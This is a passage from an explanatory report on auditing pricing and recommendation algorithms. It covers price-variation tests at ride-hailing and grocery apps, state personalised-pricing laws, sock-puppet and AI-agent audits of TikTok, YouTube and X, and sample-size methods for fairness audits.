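Lyft raised a different problem, which it called an observer effect. Dozens of people checking one route at once might look like a surge in demand and push up the price they are trying to measure. Uber made the same argument. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could do this except in an extremely busy place at rush hour. Other experts pointed out that most of the routes were in large, densely populated areas.

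That seems plausible, but it depends on how sensitive the pricing software is, which outsiders don't know. It would be better for an auditor to vary the size of the test, for example by sending 5 people to price some routes and 50 to price similar ones. If the test itself raises prices, the larger groups should see higher fares, and later quotes within each group should tend to be higher. Such an effect also can't easily explain why one person gets a 5% discount and another gets $8.24 off. Instacart said its item prices did not respond to supply and demand, so its critics did not face this problem.

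### From variation to cause

A researcher can sometimes prove that prices vary in a few minutes with only two customers. Finding the cause takes longer, partly because random assignment can look like targeting. Suppose a shop sets each customer's price by coin toss, and a researcher compares the two price groups on 20 unrelated traits, such as age, income and type of phone. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who reports only the trait that seemed to differ will mistakenly present random pricing as discrimination.

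The mistake is more tempting when groups are small. The most expensive group at the Saint Paul Target contained 5% of shoppers, or about two people in a test of ordinary size. Two people chosen at random will often have something in common, such as both being women or both being over 60.

Targeting can also look random. If a seller charges more to people who never check a rival's app, a survey of age and income may find no pattern. The lack of a link in the Instacart data therefore fits both random assignment and targeting by something the researchers did not record. Company documents suggest targeting but don't prove it, since companies often patent or advertise things they don't use. Lyft's patents describe a score for a customer's willingness to pay, and Groundwork Collaborative found material in which Instacart said its technology could use age, household income and purchase history in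 experiments.

Sometimes customers see different prices because of a software fault rather than an experiment or targeting. In 2015, Wilson and two colleagues ran 43 emulated copies of Uber's app at fixed points in Manhattan and San Francisco. They found that some users briefly saw different surge prices from their neighbours, and Uber traced this to a fault that sent out-of-date prices to random users.

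To establish a cause, an auditor needs to change one thing and keep everything else the same. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which a television cost $499 in the Target app inside a store and $599 in its car park. If the price changes whenever the same phone enters or leaves the store, location is the cause. There could still be a fairly innocent reason, such as the app showing the shelf price to people in the store and the online price to everyone else.

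It would also help to test identical copies of one customer. If ten accounts with the same details and history request a price at the same moment and get different ones, those details cannot explain the difference. If all ten get the same price, the auditor can start changing one detail at a time. The auditor would need sock puppets for this, because real volunteers can't be copied.

### Laws on personalised pricing

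American states began to regulate personalised pricing while these investigations were under way. The main state rules, as set out in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), are:

| State | In force from | What sellers must disclose or stop |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 10 November 2025 | Sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price must state: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" |
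| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for food that is exempt from sales tax |
| Connecticut | 1 July 2027 | Retailers and delivery services may not set customised prices from personal data. Other businesses that do so online must state: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" |
| New Jersey | 1 August 2027 | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries, including household goods, in either direction |

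All four have exceptions. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey allow various discounts and loyalty schemes, and Connecticut doesn't require a label on a discounted price or a genuine market price.

New York's legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June 2026, but by 2 September it had not reached the governor. Novak (2026) reports in *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* that a California bill passed both houses but then missed the deadline for a final vote. Seattle adopted a ban in October. On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and an exception for genuine discounts, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

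The state rules all depend on whether a seller used personal data, which is hard to establish by comparing prices. If Instacart described its tests accurately, they used no personal data, and all four laws would seem to permit them. The personalised discounts on Uber and Lyft would also mostly fall outside these laws, because the Maryland and New Jersey bans apply to food and groceries, and Connecticut's label applies only to price increases.

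Price comparisons can still give regulators a reason to demand records that outsiders can't get. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. According to Consumer Reports, she also complained that customers could reach the company's disclosure page only by clicking on fine print. Even if displayed prominently, New York's wording would not tell shoppers which data the seller used or, unlike Connecticut's, whether the price went up or down.

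Enforcement also varies. Maryland gives a company 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act, and its law does not let customers sue. Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that everyone seemed to agree the law was "pretty toothless". In New Jersey, customers can sue and may receive three times their losses.

A shop could also get around a law that restricts price increases based on personal data but allows discounts. Suppose it charges $10 and uses personal data to add $2 for some customers. It could instead raise the standard price to $12 and use the same data to give everyone else $2 off. Each customer would pay the same as before, so an auditor who recorded only the final prices could not tell the two schemes apart.

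## Using fake accounts to test recommendation systems

A recommendation system decides which videos or posts to show each person, based largely on what that person has watched, liked and followed. No two volunteers have the same history, so researchers often use fake accounts, called sock puppets, whose histories they control.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation system as a function A(S, H). S is the set of signals the platform can see or guess about a user, such as age and location. H is the history of everything the platform has shown the user and how the user responded. The function gives a probability for each item that could come next. An auditor can set much of S by filling in a profile, but can build up H only by using the account. Every video an account watches can change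 what the platform shows it next, whereas applying to the lender in the earlier example doesn't change the lender's rule.

### The steps of an audit

EU law bans platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. Researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia used sock puppets to test whether TikTok complied. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the procedure:

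1. Create the accounts. The researchers set up accounts for fictional minors and adults, partly by hand, because platforms may ask for a phone number or a CAPTCHA.
2. Train them. Each account had one interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics) and signalled it by watching videos on that subject.
3. Record the recommendations. Software went through the feed, kept reacting in line with the account's interest, and saved what TikTok showed.
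4. Vary one factor. The minors and adults had identical interests, so the adult accounts served as the control.
5. Classify and compare. The researchers sorted the videos into paid advertisements, labelled promotions, unlabelled promotions and ordinary content, and measured how well each type matched the account's interest.

TikTok seems to have complied with the law as written, since it limited the targeting of paid advertisements at minors. But promotional videos, mostly by influencers, matched the minors' interests much more closely than paid advertisements matched those of adults. Unlabeled promotions matched most closely. This could happen without TikTok intending to sell things to minors, because a system that recommends beauty videos to anyone who watches them will also recommend beauty promotions unless its designers exclude them. KInIT describes this as a gap in the regulation, which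 seems fair.

A comparison of two fake accounts can find no difference either because the platform treats them alike or because it never registered that they differed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked for the second possibility. The study trained accounts to search for and watch partisan channels, then examined each account's main feed to see whether TikTok had picked up the intended politics. After this check, it compared the order in which TikTok displayed comments.

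An account's history can also carry over from one test to the next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once. It also ran the software on machines inside the country, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language.

Training a fake account doesn't have to take long. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran dozens of automated TikTok accounts that signalled their interests mainly by lingering on certain videos. The Journal reported that the app identified many of those interests within two hours, and some within 40 minutes.

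KInIT also summarises *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), in which accounts took a side on US politics, climate change, vaccines or the flat-earth theory. They watched, liked and bookmarked videos on their side and skipped opposing ones after a second or two. The recommendations generally drifted towards each account's interest and its side of the argument. The drift was strong for US politics, but the researchers found a strong neutralising effect for topics associated with misinformation. An auditor who tested only one of these topics would have described TikTok's policy wrongly.

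### A hundred thousand viewers on YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) is the largest audit of this kind. The researchers trained 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers then recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage and had the puppet follow a trail of 20 "up next" recommendations from a starting video.

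They estimated each video's politics from the Twitter users who had shared it. If those users followed R well-known figures on the right and L on the left, then

slant = (R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 to +1. Videos below −0.6 counted as very left and those at +0.6 or above as very right.

| | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage video in the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
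| First eight homepage videos in that category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Change in the share of such videos along the trail | roughly stable | up 37% |
| Average slant of such videos, start to end of trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |

YouTube clearly adapted to the accounts' politics, but it barely led them to more extreme videos. The researchers also counted recommendations from channels that earlier studies had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step of the trail and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one. The low rates at each step largely account for that higher figure, because they add up over the trail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of producing such a channel, about 33% of accounts (1 − 0.98²⁰) would encounter at least one.

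The sock puppets always accepted the next recommendation, which real viewers don't do. The 36.1% figure therefore describes people who never choose a video for themselves. It may also be an undercount, because the lists covered 37.9% of the channels at the first step but only 21.6% at the last.

Haroon and colleagues also found signs of a right-wing bias. Accounts trained on centrist videos got a centrist video as their first recommendation 30.1% of the time and a right or very-right one 44.4% of the time. Accounts trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations. The ranking could have caused this, but YouTube might instead have had more right-wing political videos, or its right-wing videos might have been more popular.

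To separate the algorithm's effect from a viewer's own choices, researchers need to estimate what the same person would have watched without making any choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), using bots that first replayed a real person's viewing history. One bot then kept copying that person, while others picked recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, especially when those people watched a lot of it.

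This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' result, because recommendations can lean towards a viewer's politics and still be more moderate than what the viewer would have picked. Haroon's very-left accounts had watched nothing but very-left videos, yet only a third of the videos on their first screen were very left.

### Why audits of one platform disagree

Earlier audits disagreed about whether YouTube favours popular mainstream videos or niche, extreme ones. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested whether the audit methods could explain the disagreement.

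The researchers trained each account on 32 videos, either fringe ones with about 25,000 views on average or mainstream ones on the same topics with about 5.9 million. Each account then started from either an obscure video with 7,100 views or a popular one with 3.8 million. The researchers tested all four combinations of training and starting video. The accounts being compared reached each step within seconds of each other and from the same location, so new uploads or regional differences could not explain the results.

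The starting video mattered significantly more than the training because recent viewing strongly influenced the recommendations. Two auditors could therefore train identical accounts on the same day and reach opposite conclusions if one started from a conspiracy video and the other from a news clip. This may be a problem for the trails in the 100,000-account audit, which also began from a chosen video, but less so for its homepage results.

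Session length also matters when recommendations depend heavily on recent viewing. In the counterfactual-bot study, partisan accounts switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 of them. The homepage changed more slowly. An auditor who stopped five videos after the switch would conclude that earlier viewing has a lasting effect, while one who checked only the side recommendations after 40 would conclude that it has almost none.

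No audit can explore all the paths a viewer might take. Chandio and colleagues found at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so ten steps give at least 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, possible paths. Each path needs its own account because watching one video changes the later recommendations. The researchers followed five of these paths. They also found that auditors can save effort by using browser cookies instead of full accounts and by not playing training videos to the end. Haroon and colleagues had already used both methods.

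On X, an auditor must also decide whom each account follows. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which an account's first few friends affected how politically uniform its network became. The number of accounts followed also matters, because in 2023 about half of the posts that X considered for its main feed came from accounts the user followed. An account that follows ten people therefore gives the system little to choose from.

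Researchers may not even mean the same thing by "amplification". *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the 2024 US election, compares accounts with different politics. For left-leaning accounts, its measure is

amplification = ((E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%,

where E is the weighted number of times a given author appears per 1,000 posts. If the author appears 9 times for left-leaning accounts and 4 times for balanced ones, amplification is 100%. Morosini and colleagues instead compare X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed. Suppose the algorithm doubled an author's share of the feed for everyone equally. They would report amplification of 100%, while the other measure would give zero.

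The results can also go out of date. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce earlier audits and reported poor reproducibility and findings that held only briefly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) comes with a warning that TikTok's frequent updates may break the study's software. Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces a way to test the mobile app. A disagreement between two audits is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, unless both used the same version of the platform, starting point and measure.

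### AI agents as users on X

Most sock puppets follow a script, such as "like every video with this hashtag". Scripts are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the accounts don't behave like typical users. Scripts also often make it hard to separate the effect of who a user is from the effect of what the user does. An auditor who wants to know how X treats older people might create a 25-year-old who likes posts about music and a 55-year-old who likes posts about pensions. If their feeds differ, the cause could be their ages or their likes.

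In symbols, let π be the rule by which an account reacts to posts, s₁ and s₀ two profiles, and Y some feature of the resulting feed, such as its share of toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues want to estimate

E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

in which only the profile changes. The example above instead gives E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀], in which the behaviour changes too.

The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, operate the accounts. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey-based classification of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. GPT-4o got the same instructions for all 80. Twenty accounts had the persona's own profile, 20 had a different age, 20 had a different gender, and 20 had a different location. X could tell the age from the birth date, but would have had to infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address.

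The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on election day. Every day, each account had eight sessions of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic "For You" feed and half on the chronological "Following" feed. The model read each post and chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts in total.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Implied share of For You feed | Relative change | Change for left-leaning personas | Change for right-leaning personas |
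|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The algorithm increased right-leaning content by about the same proportion for both political groups. Personalisation does not easily explain this, because it should have given left-leaning users more left-leaning posts. The result looks more like a general tilt to the right. But the experiment took place just after Donald Trump had won the election, when posts by his supporters may have been unusually popular with everyone. A similar experiment in a quieter month would help to settle this.

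The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. The agents chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so X influenced both feeds. If those suggestions were biased, the comparison would miss that part of the bias. Because the For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

TikTok's recommendations seem to have favoured Republican content in 2024. In *TikTok's Recommendations Skewed Towards Republican Content During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Race* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues report 323 experiments with bots in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts trained on Republican content received about 11.8% more party-aligned recommendations than accounts trained on Democratic content.

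#### What did the profiles change?

Morosini and colleagues found that changing the age, gender or location on a profile had little effect on X's feeds on average. Of 18 average effects, two were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. But when they looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Combined tests also rejected the hypothesis that profiles had no effect, for every type of content measured. The researchers conclude that the same change can have opposite effects on different kinds of user, and that these effects cancel out in the average.

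This possibility matters because an audit that reports only averages would miss it. But with only 20 accounts per group, the researchers rightly call the analysis exploratory. Chance could also matter more than usual, because an account that happens to like an unusual post early may get a different feed for days. It would be useful to split accounts with identical profiles into two random groups and see how often the same tests find a difference by chance.

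#### How realistic are the agents?

The agents reacted to the content of posts, which simple scripts can't do, but they were still unusual users. All had new accounts and never posted, and their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. GPT-4o's behavior may also differ from that of a real person of the given type. Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters less for comparisons between profiles, because every account in a persona shares the same bias. That is right if the bias adds the same amount to each group's result, but the bias could still affect the overall levels in the table.

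Timing may be a bigger problem than the researchers acknowledge. Platforms can treat the time someone spends on a post as a sign of interest, and an agent has to wait for the language model's answer before it can skip a post. KInIT's researchers chose a fast transcription tool for this reason. When a video lasts 10 to 15 seconds, even a pause of a few seconds can suggest that the viewer likes it.

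KInIT gave the language model a smaller role. The model labels each video's topic and viewpoint, and a fixed rule then decides whether to watch, like or skip it. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the subject, and the viewpoint 90% to 100% of the time. The fixed rule makes an account's behaviour less varied than a full persona would, but anyone can read the rule and see why the account liked a video. That seems more important than variety in an audit that regulators might rely on.

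Agents cost less than recruiting people but are harder to scale than scripts. The X experiment needed an email address for every account, internet addresses that matched the accounts' supposed locations, and a system for unlocking accounts that X had blocked. It used 1,120 accounts, about a hundredth of the number in the YouTube audit, whose agents did not log in.

Software that can operate an app from its screen could reduce the upkeep. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues) describes agents that learn to search, scroll and click from an auditor's demonstrations, so layout changes are less likely to break them. It also proposes a test of whether a platform honours a user's request to turn off personalisation. The agent records the mix of topics before and after the request, and flags a problem if the mix stays nearly the same. As described, the test would also flag a platform that had never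 personalised the feed. Adding a control account with a different history would fix this, because the two accounts' feeds should become more alike once personalisation stops.

### What real users add

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real people. The researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed.

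The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. More than a year later, Morosini and colleagues found a similar political tilt using fake accounts and a different way of classifying posts. Because the two studies agree, it is less likely that either result is an artefact of its method.

Studies of real users can also measure effects on opinion, which sock puppets can't do because they have no opinions. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because people who had started following conservative activists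 on the algorithmic feed kept following them afterwards. If so, the algorithm also affects what long-standing users see in their chronological feeds, and comparing the two feeds will understate the algorithm's total influence.

This realism leaves researchers with less control. Participants do not always stay on the assigned feed, though about 89% of the group with the extension did. Researchers also cannot vary a participant's age or repeat the same seven weeks. Studies without random assignment have even less control. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which examines how visible different accounts were on Twitter before it became X, describes what users experienced and does not claim to isolate the algorithm's effect from their preferences.

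### Comparing the findings with X's published code

X is unusual because outsiders can compare their findings with some of its code. The company published parts of its recommendation system in 2023, updated them in September 2025 and released a rewritten version in January 2026. The core of the 2023 system is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is the predicted probability that the user will react in a certain way and each w is the value X gives to that reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. They add that X had cut the reply weight to 5 by August 2026.

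The change in weights could reverse the order of two posts. For example, one post might have a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another 10% and 2%. Counting only those reactions, the old weights give scores of 0.285 and 0.32, so the second post ranks higher. If the weight for likes is unchanged, the new weights give 0.20 and 0.15, so the first ranks higher.

Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation and ran it on posts about the 2024 election. They found that posts linking to unreliable sources benefited because many predicted likes and reposts could make up for few predicted replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage, but requiring a minimum level of predicted replies or quotations was more effective. The simulation offers a plausible mechanism for what audits have observed, but it can't confirm that the mechanism operates on X, because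 X had not released the trained model that produces the predictions. Li and Gao also treat replies as a sign of careful thought, an assumption that may not hold for online arguments.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 places where the code depends on something X had not published, including the ranking models. All 30 weights in the release were zero, as placeholders for values that X sets elsewhere. They also found old code that no longer runs, which a careless reader could mistake for current policy.

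The code neither confirms nor contradicts the political tilt. It includes a label for whether a post leans left or right, but according to a comment in the code, X uses this only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. The tilt could still come from the unpublished models, which learn from users' reactions and could produce it without an explicit political rule.

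It could also come from a rule that looks neutral. The 2023 code boosted posts by anyone with a paid blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else. If conservatives were more likely to pay, this would have promoted conservative posts. But these boosts can't be the whole explanation, because a Twitter study done before the checkmark was for sale found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The 2025 code no longer applies the boosts, although the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status.

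Dates are another obstacle. The AI-agent experiment took place in November 2024, between the releases of July 2023 and September 2025, so neither release necessarily describes the system the experiment tested. Gauthier's experiment took place in the summer of 2023, so it matches the July 2023 release more closely.

Researchers also criticized the January 2026 release, saying it did not offer the kind of transparency that would help people understand X, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In July, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all of its code and invite third parties to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A larger release followed in August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a company vice-president as saying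 that outsiders can now run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker.

X's published ranker should make a direct test more feasible, though nobody seems to have published such a test yet. Sock puppets would suit it well, because the auditor knows everything each account has done. The auditor could feed an account's history and the posts from its feed into the published ranker, then compare the resulting order with the one X displayed. Large and consistent differences would suggest that something other than the published ranker affects the feed. Even if the orders matched perfectly, the auditor could not see which posts X had removed before ranking the rest.

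## How many queries it takes to measure one property

The lender in the earlier example treats each query separately, unlike a social media feed. An auditor can therefore calculate in advance how many queries a given level of precision requires, as long as the system answers the auditor as it answers everyone else.

### The demographic parity gap

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If π(x) = 1 means that the lender approves applicant x, the gap between groups A and B is

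Δ = P(π(x) = 1 | A) − P(π(x) = 1 | B).

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that an auditor can estimate this property from queries and answers alone. ProPublica, by contrast, also needed two years of arrest records to calculate error rates for COMPAS.

Like the gap in those error rates, a demographic parity gap does not show that the system uses group membership. The lender ignores group membership, but would still have a gap if one group had lower credit scores on average.

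To estimate the gap, the auditor submits n random applicants from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. Suppose the lender approves 470 of 770 applicants from group A and 400 of 770 from group B. The estimate is 61.0% − 51.9%, or 9.1 percentage points. Other random applicants would have given a slightly different answer. If the true approval rates are p_A and p_B, the standard error is

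√[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n],

and about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Here that margin is 4.9 points, so the true gap is probably between 4.2 and 14.0 points.

Before the audit, the auditor doesn't know the approval rates. The cautious choice is to assume that both are 50%, which makes the standard error as large as possible. For a margin of ε, the auditor then needs

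n = 1.96² / (2ε²) ≈ 1.92 / ε²

queries per group. Halving the margin quadruples the cost.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Queries per group, worst case | Queries per group if the rates are 10% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 770 | 210 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 1,320 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 5,280 |
| 0.5 points | 76,800 | 21,100 |

Reliably detecting a gap takes more queries than the table suggests. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, an auditor with 770 queries per group will get an estimate above the 5-point margin of error only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,570 queries per group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) provides formulas for calculating such sample sizes, though it advises treating the results as rough approximations.

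The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision, which is why *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* measures the effort an audit takes by the minimum number of samples it needs from each group. If only 10% of an auditor's 1,540 decisions concern group B, the worst-case margin of error is 8.3 points, compared with 5 for an even split.

Ajarra and Basu define unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups. When an auditor compares several groups, chance tends to inflate the largest estimated gap. If four groups all have a true approval rate of 50%, an auditor who samples 770 people from each will find a largest gap of about 3.7 points on average.

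### Why the size of the model doesn't matter

The formula does not depend on how the system works. A 1-point margin takes at most about 19,200 queries per group whether the lender uses a single cut-off or a language model with a trillion parameters. The auditor only counts approvals, and the uncertainty in that count depends on the approval rates and the number of applicants. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

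Ajarra and Basu note that the number of queries usually needed to reconstruct a model also grows with the complexity of the set of candidate rules, so an auditor who copies a model just to measure one gap may use far more queries than necessary.

### Choosing the queries

Random sampling wastes queries on cases whose answers the auditor could have predicted. Suppose the auditor assumes that the lender uses a cut-off, and has already seen it refuse a score of 600 and approve a score of 640. Only the decisions on scores in between are still uncertain, so a query at 750 would add nothing. Suppose also that 8% of group A and 12% of group B fall in that range, spread evenly across it, and that 50% of A and 40% of B score higher. The gap between the two groups' approval rates is then between about 6 and 10 percentage points, and one query at 620 would halve that range.

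The method in *Audit Me If You Can*, called BAFA, applies this idea to language models that score texts. It works as follows:

1. Query the system on a small starting sample from both groups.
2. Train two stand-ins, both versions of a small language model called BERT. Each must match all the system's answers so far to within a small tolerance. Subject to that, one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
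3. Use the midpoint between their two gaps as the estimate.
4. Find the texts on which the stand-ins' scores differ most, query the system on those, and repeat until the two gaps are close enough.

The researchers measured a gap in ranking accuracy instead of the demographic parity gap. For each group, they calculated the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen true case, such as a toxic comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If that chance is 90% for one group and 76% for the other, the gap is 0.14. Unlike demographic parity, this requires the auditor to know the right answers.

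The researchers tested BAFA on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which estimated people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to first fall below a target.

| System | Target error | Random sampling by group | Stand-ins with random queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
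| Biased detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Biased detector | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The main result is a 41-fold reduction in queries, from 5,956 to 144. Most of this came from the stand-ins, which reduced the number 13-fold even with random queries. Choosing the queries reduced it by a further factor of three. The exact reduction is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for random sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

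The results for GPT-4.1-mini are more relevant to real audits but less impressive. BAFA did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. The true gap was about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without making any queries would have met the 0.05 target.

An auditor also has to know when to stop. The researchers could compare each estimate with the true gap, but an auditor has only the interval between the two stand-ins. That interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the biased detector, but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because BERT is a poor imitation of a much larger model. The misses averaged only about 0.01, but that is large when the gap itself may be 0.02. So the size of the model can matter a lot for methods that save queries by imitating it, though it doesn't affect random sampling.

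BAFA also needs a lot of computing. The researchers' 196 runs took 828 hours on graphics processors, or about four hours each. Saving 1,400 short queries to a cheap commercial model may not be worth that much computing. BAFA makes more sense when the operator limits the number of queries.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a way to do the computing before the audit. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five variables and measured each one's gap on 10,000 further cases. They then used 1,155 of these classifiers to train a model that predicts a classifier's gap from its answers to n queries. An auditor could reuse such a predictor many times, but trusting it would be risky if the audited system were very different from the classifiers it was trained on.

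### Measuring the gap without copying the model

Companies may resist audits because the answers could help someone copy their model. Ajarra and Basu try to reduce this risk with what they call bias probes. The auditor submits a pair of people, one from each group, and the owner returns only the difference between the two decisions:

f(x_A, x_B) = π(x_A) − π(x_B).

The result is +1 if the lender approves only the person from group A, −1 if it approves only the person from group B, and 0 if it approves both or refuses both. The average result equals the demographic parity gap however the auditor pairs people up, as long as the people sampled from each group are representative of it. The auditor can also compare pairs at different income levels or ages to see where the gap is largest.

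Ajarra and Basu's algorithm saves queries by keeping a list of possible difference functions and querying only pairs for which those functions give different values. In tests on three datasets, including COMPAS, it generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than random sampling or reconstruction. Reconstruction could bring the error to essentially zero when it found the exact model.

They measure how much an audit reveals in bits. If N candidate models were possible before the audit and M still fit the answers afterwards, the audit has revealed

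log₂(N / M) bits.

In the paper's illustration, an audit that narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20 reveals log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits. Identifying the model would take log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. These numbers are made up to explain the measure and aren't evidence of how much a real audit reveals. In the paper's experiments, bias probes leaked much less than reconstruction, but the graph seems to measure leakage by counting the individual decisions the auditor saw. That favours bias probes, which never show those decisions directly.

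The saving per query may be modest. If the lender approves half of each group and the two decisions are independent, seeing both decisions reveals 2 bits, while seeing only their difference reveals 1.5.

Ajarra and Basu also prove that recovering the model from bias probes is computationally hard. Specifically, they show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most B paired queries could tell apart every model on a given list, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But the result concerns the worst case, and someone copying a model doesn't need the smallest possible set of queries or a perfect copy.

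An auditor who can choose the pairs freely can also defeat the protection easily. Suppose a reply of +1 shows that the lender approved Anna and refused Ben. If the auditor then keeps pairing Ben with other people from Anna's group, each reply reveals the other person's decision. Ajarra and Basu limit this by making the auditor fix the method of pairing in advance, so confidentiality depends on this restriction as well as on hiding individual decisions.

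How much an ordinary audit reveals about a model depends on how simple the model is. The 1,540 yes-or-no answers in the lender example can reveal at most 1,540 bits. An arbitrary rule for the lender's 22,040,000 possible applications would take 22,040,000 bits to specify, so the audit would leave nearly all of it unknown. But if the auditor knows that the rule is a single cut-off between 300 and 850, about nine bits are enough to identify it, and the same audit would probably come very close to finding the cut-off.

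### Letting the owner do most of the work

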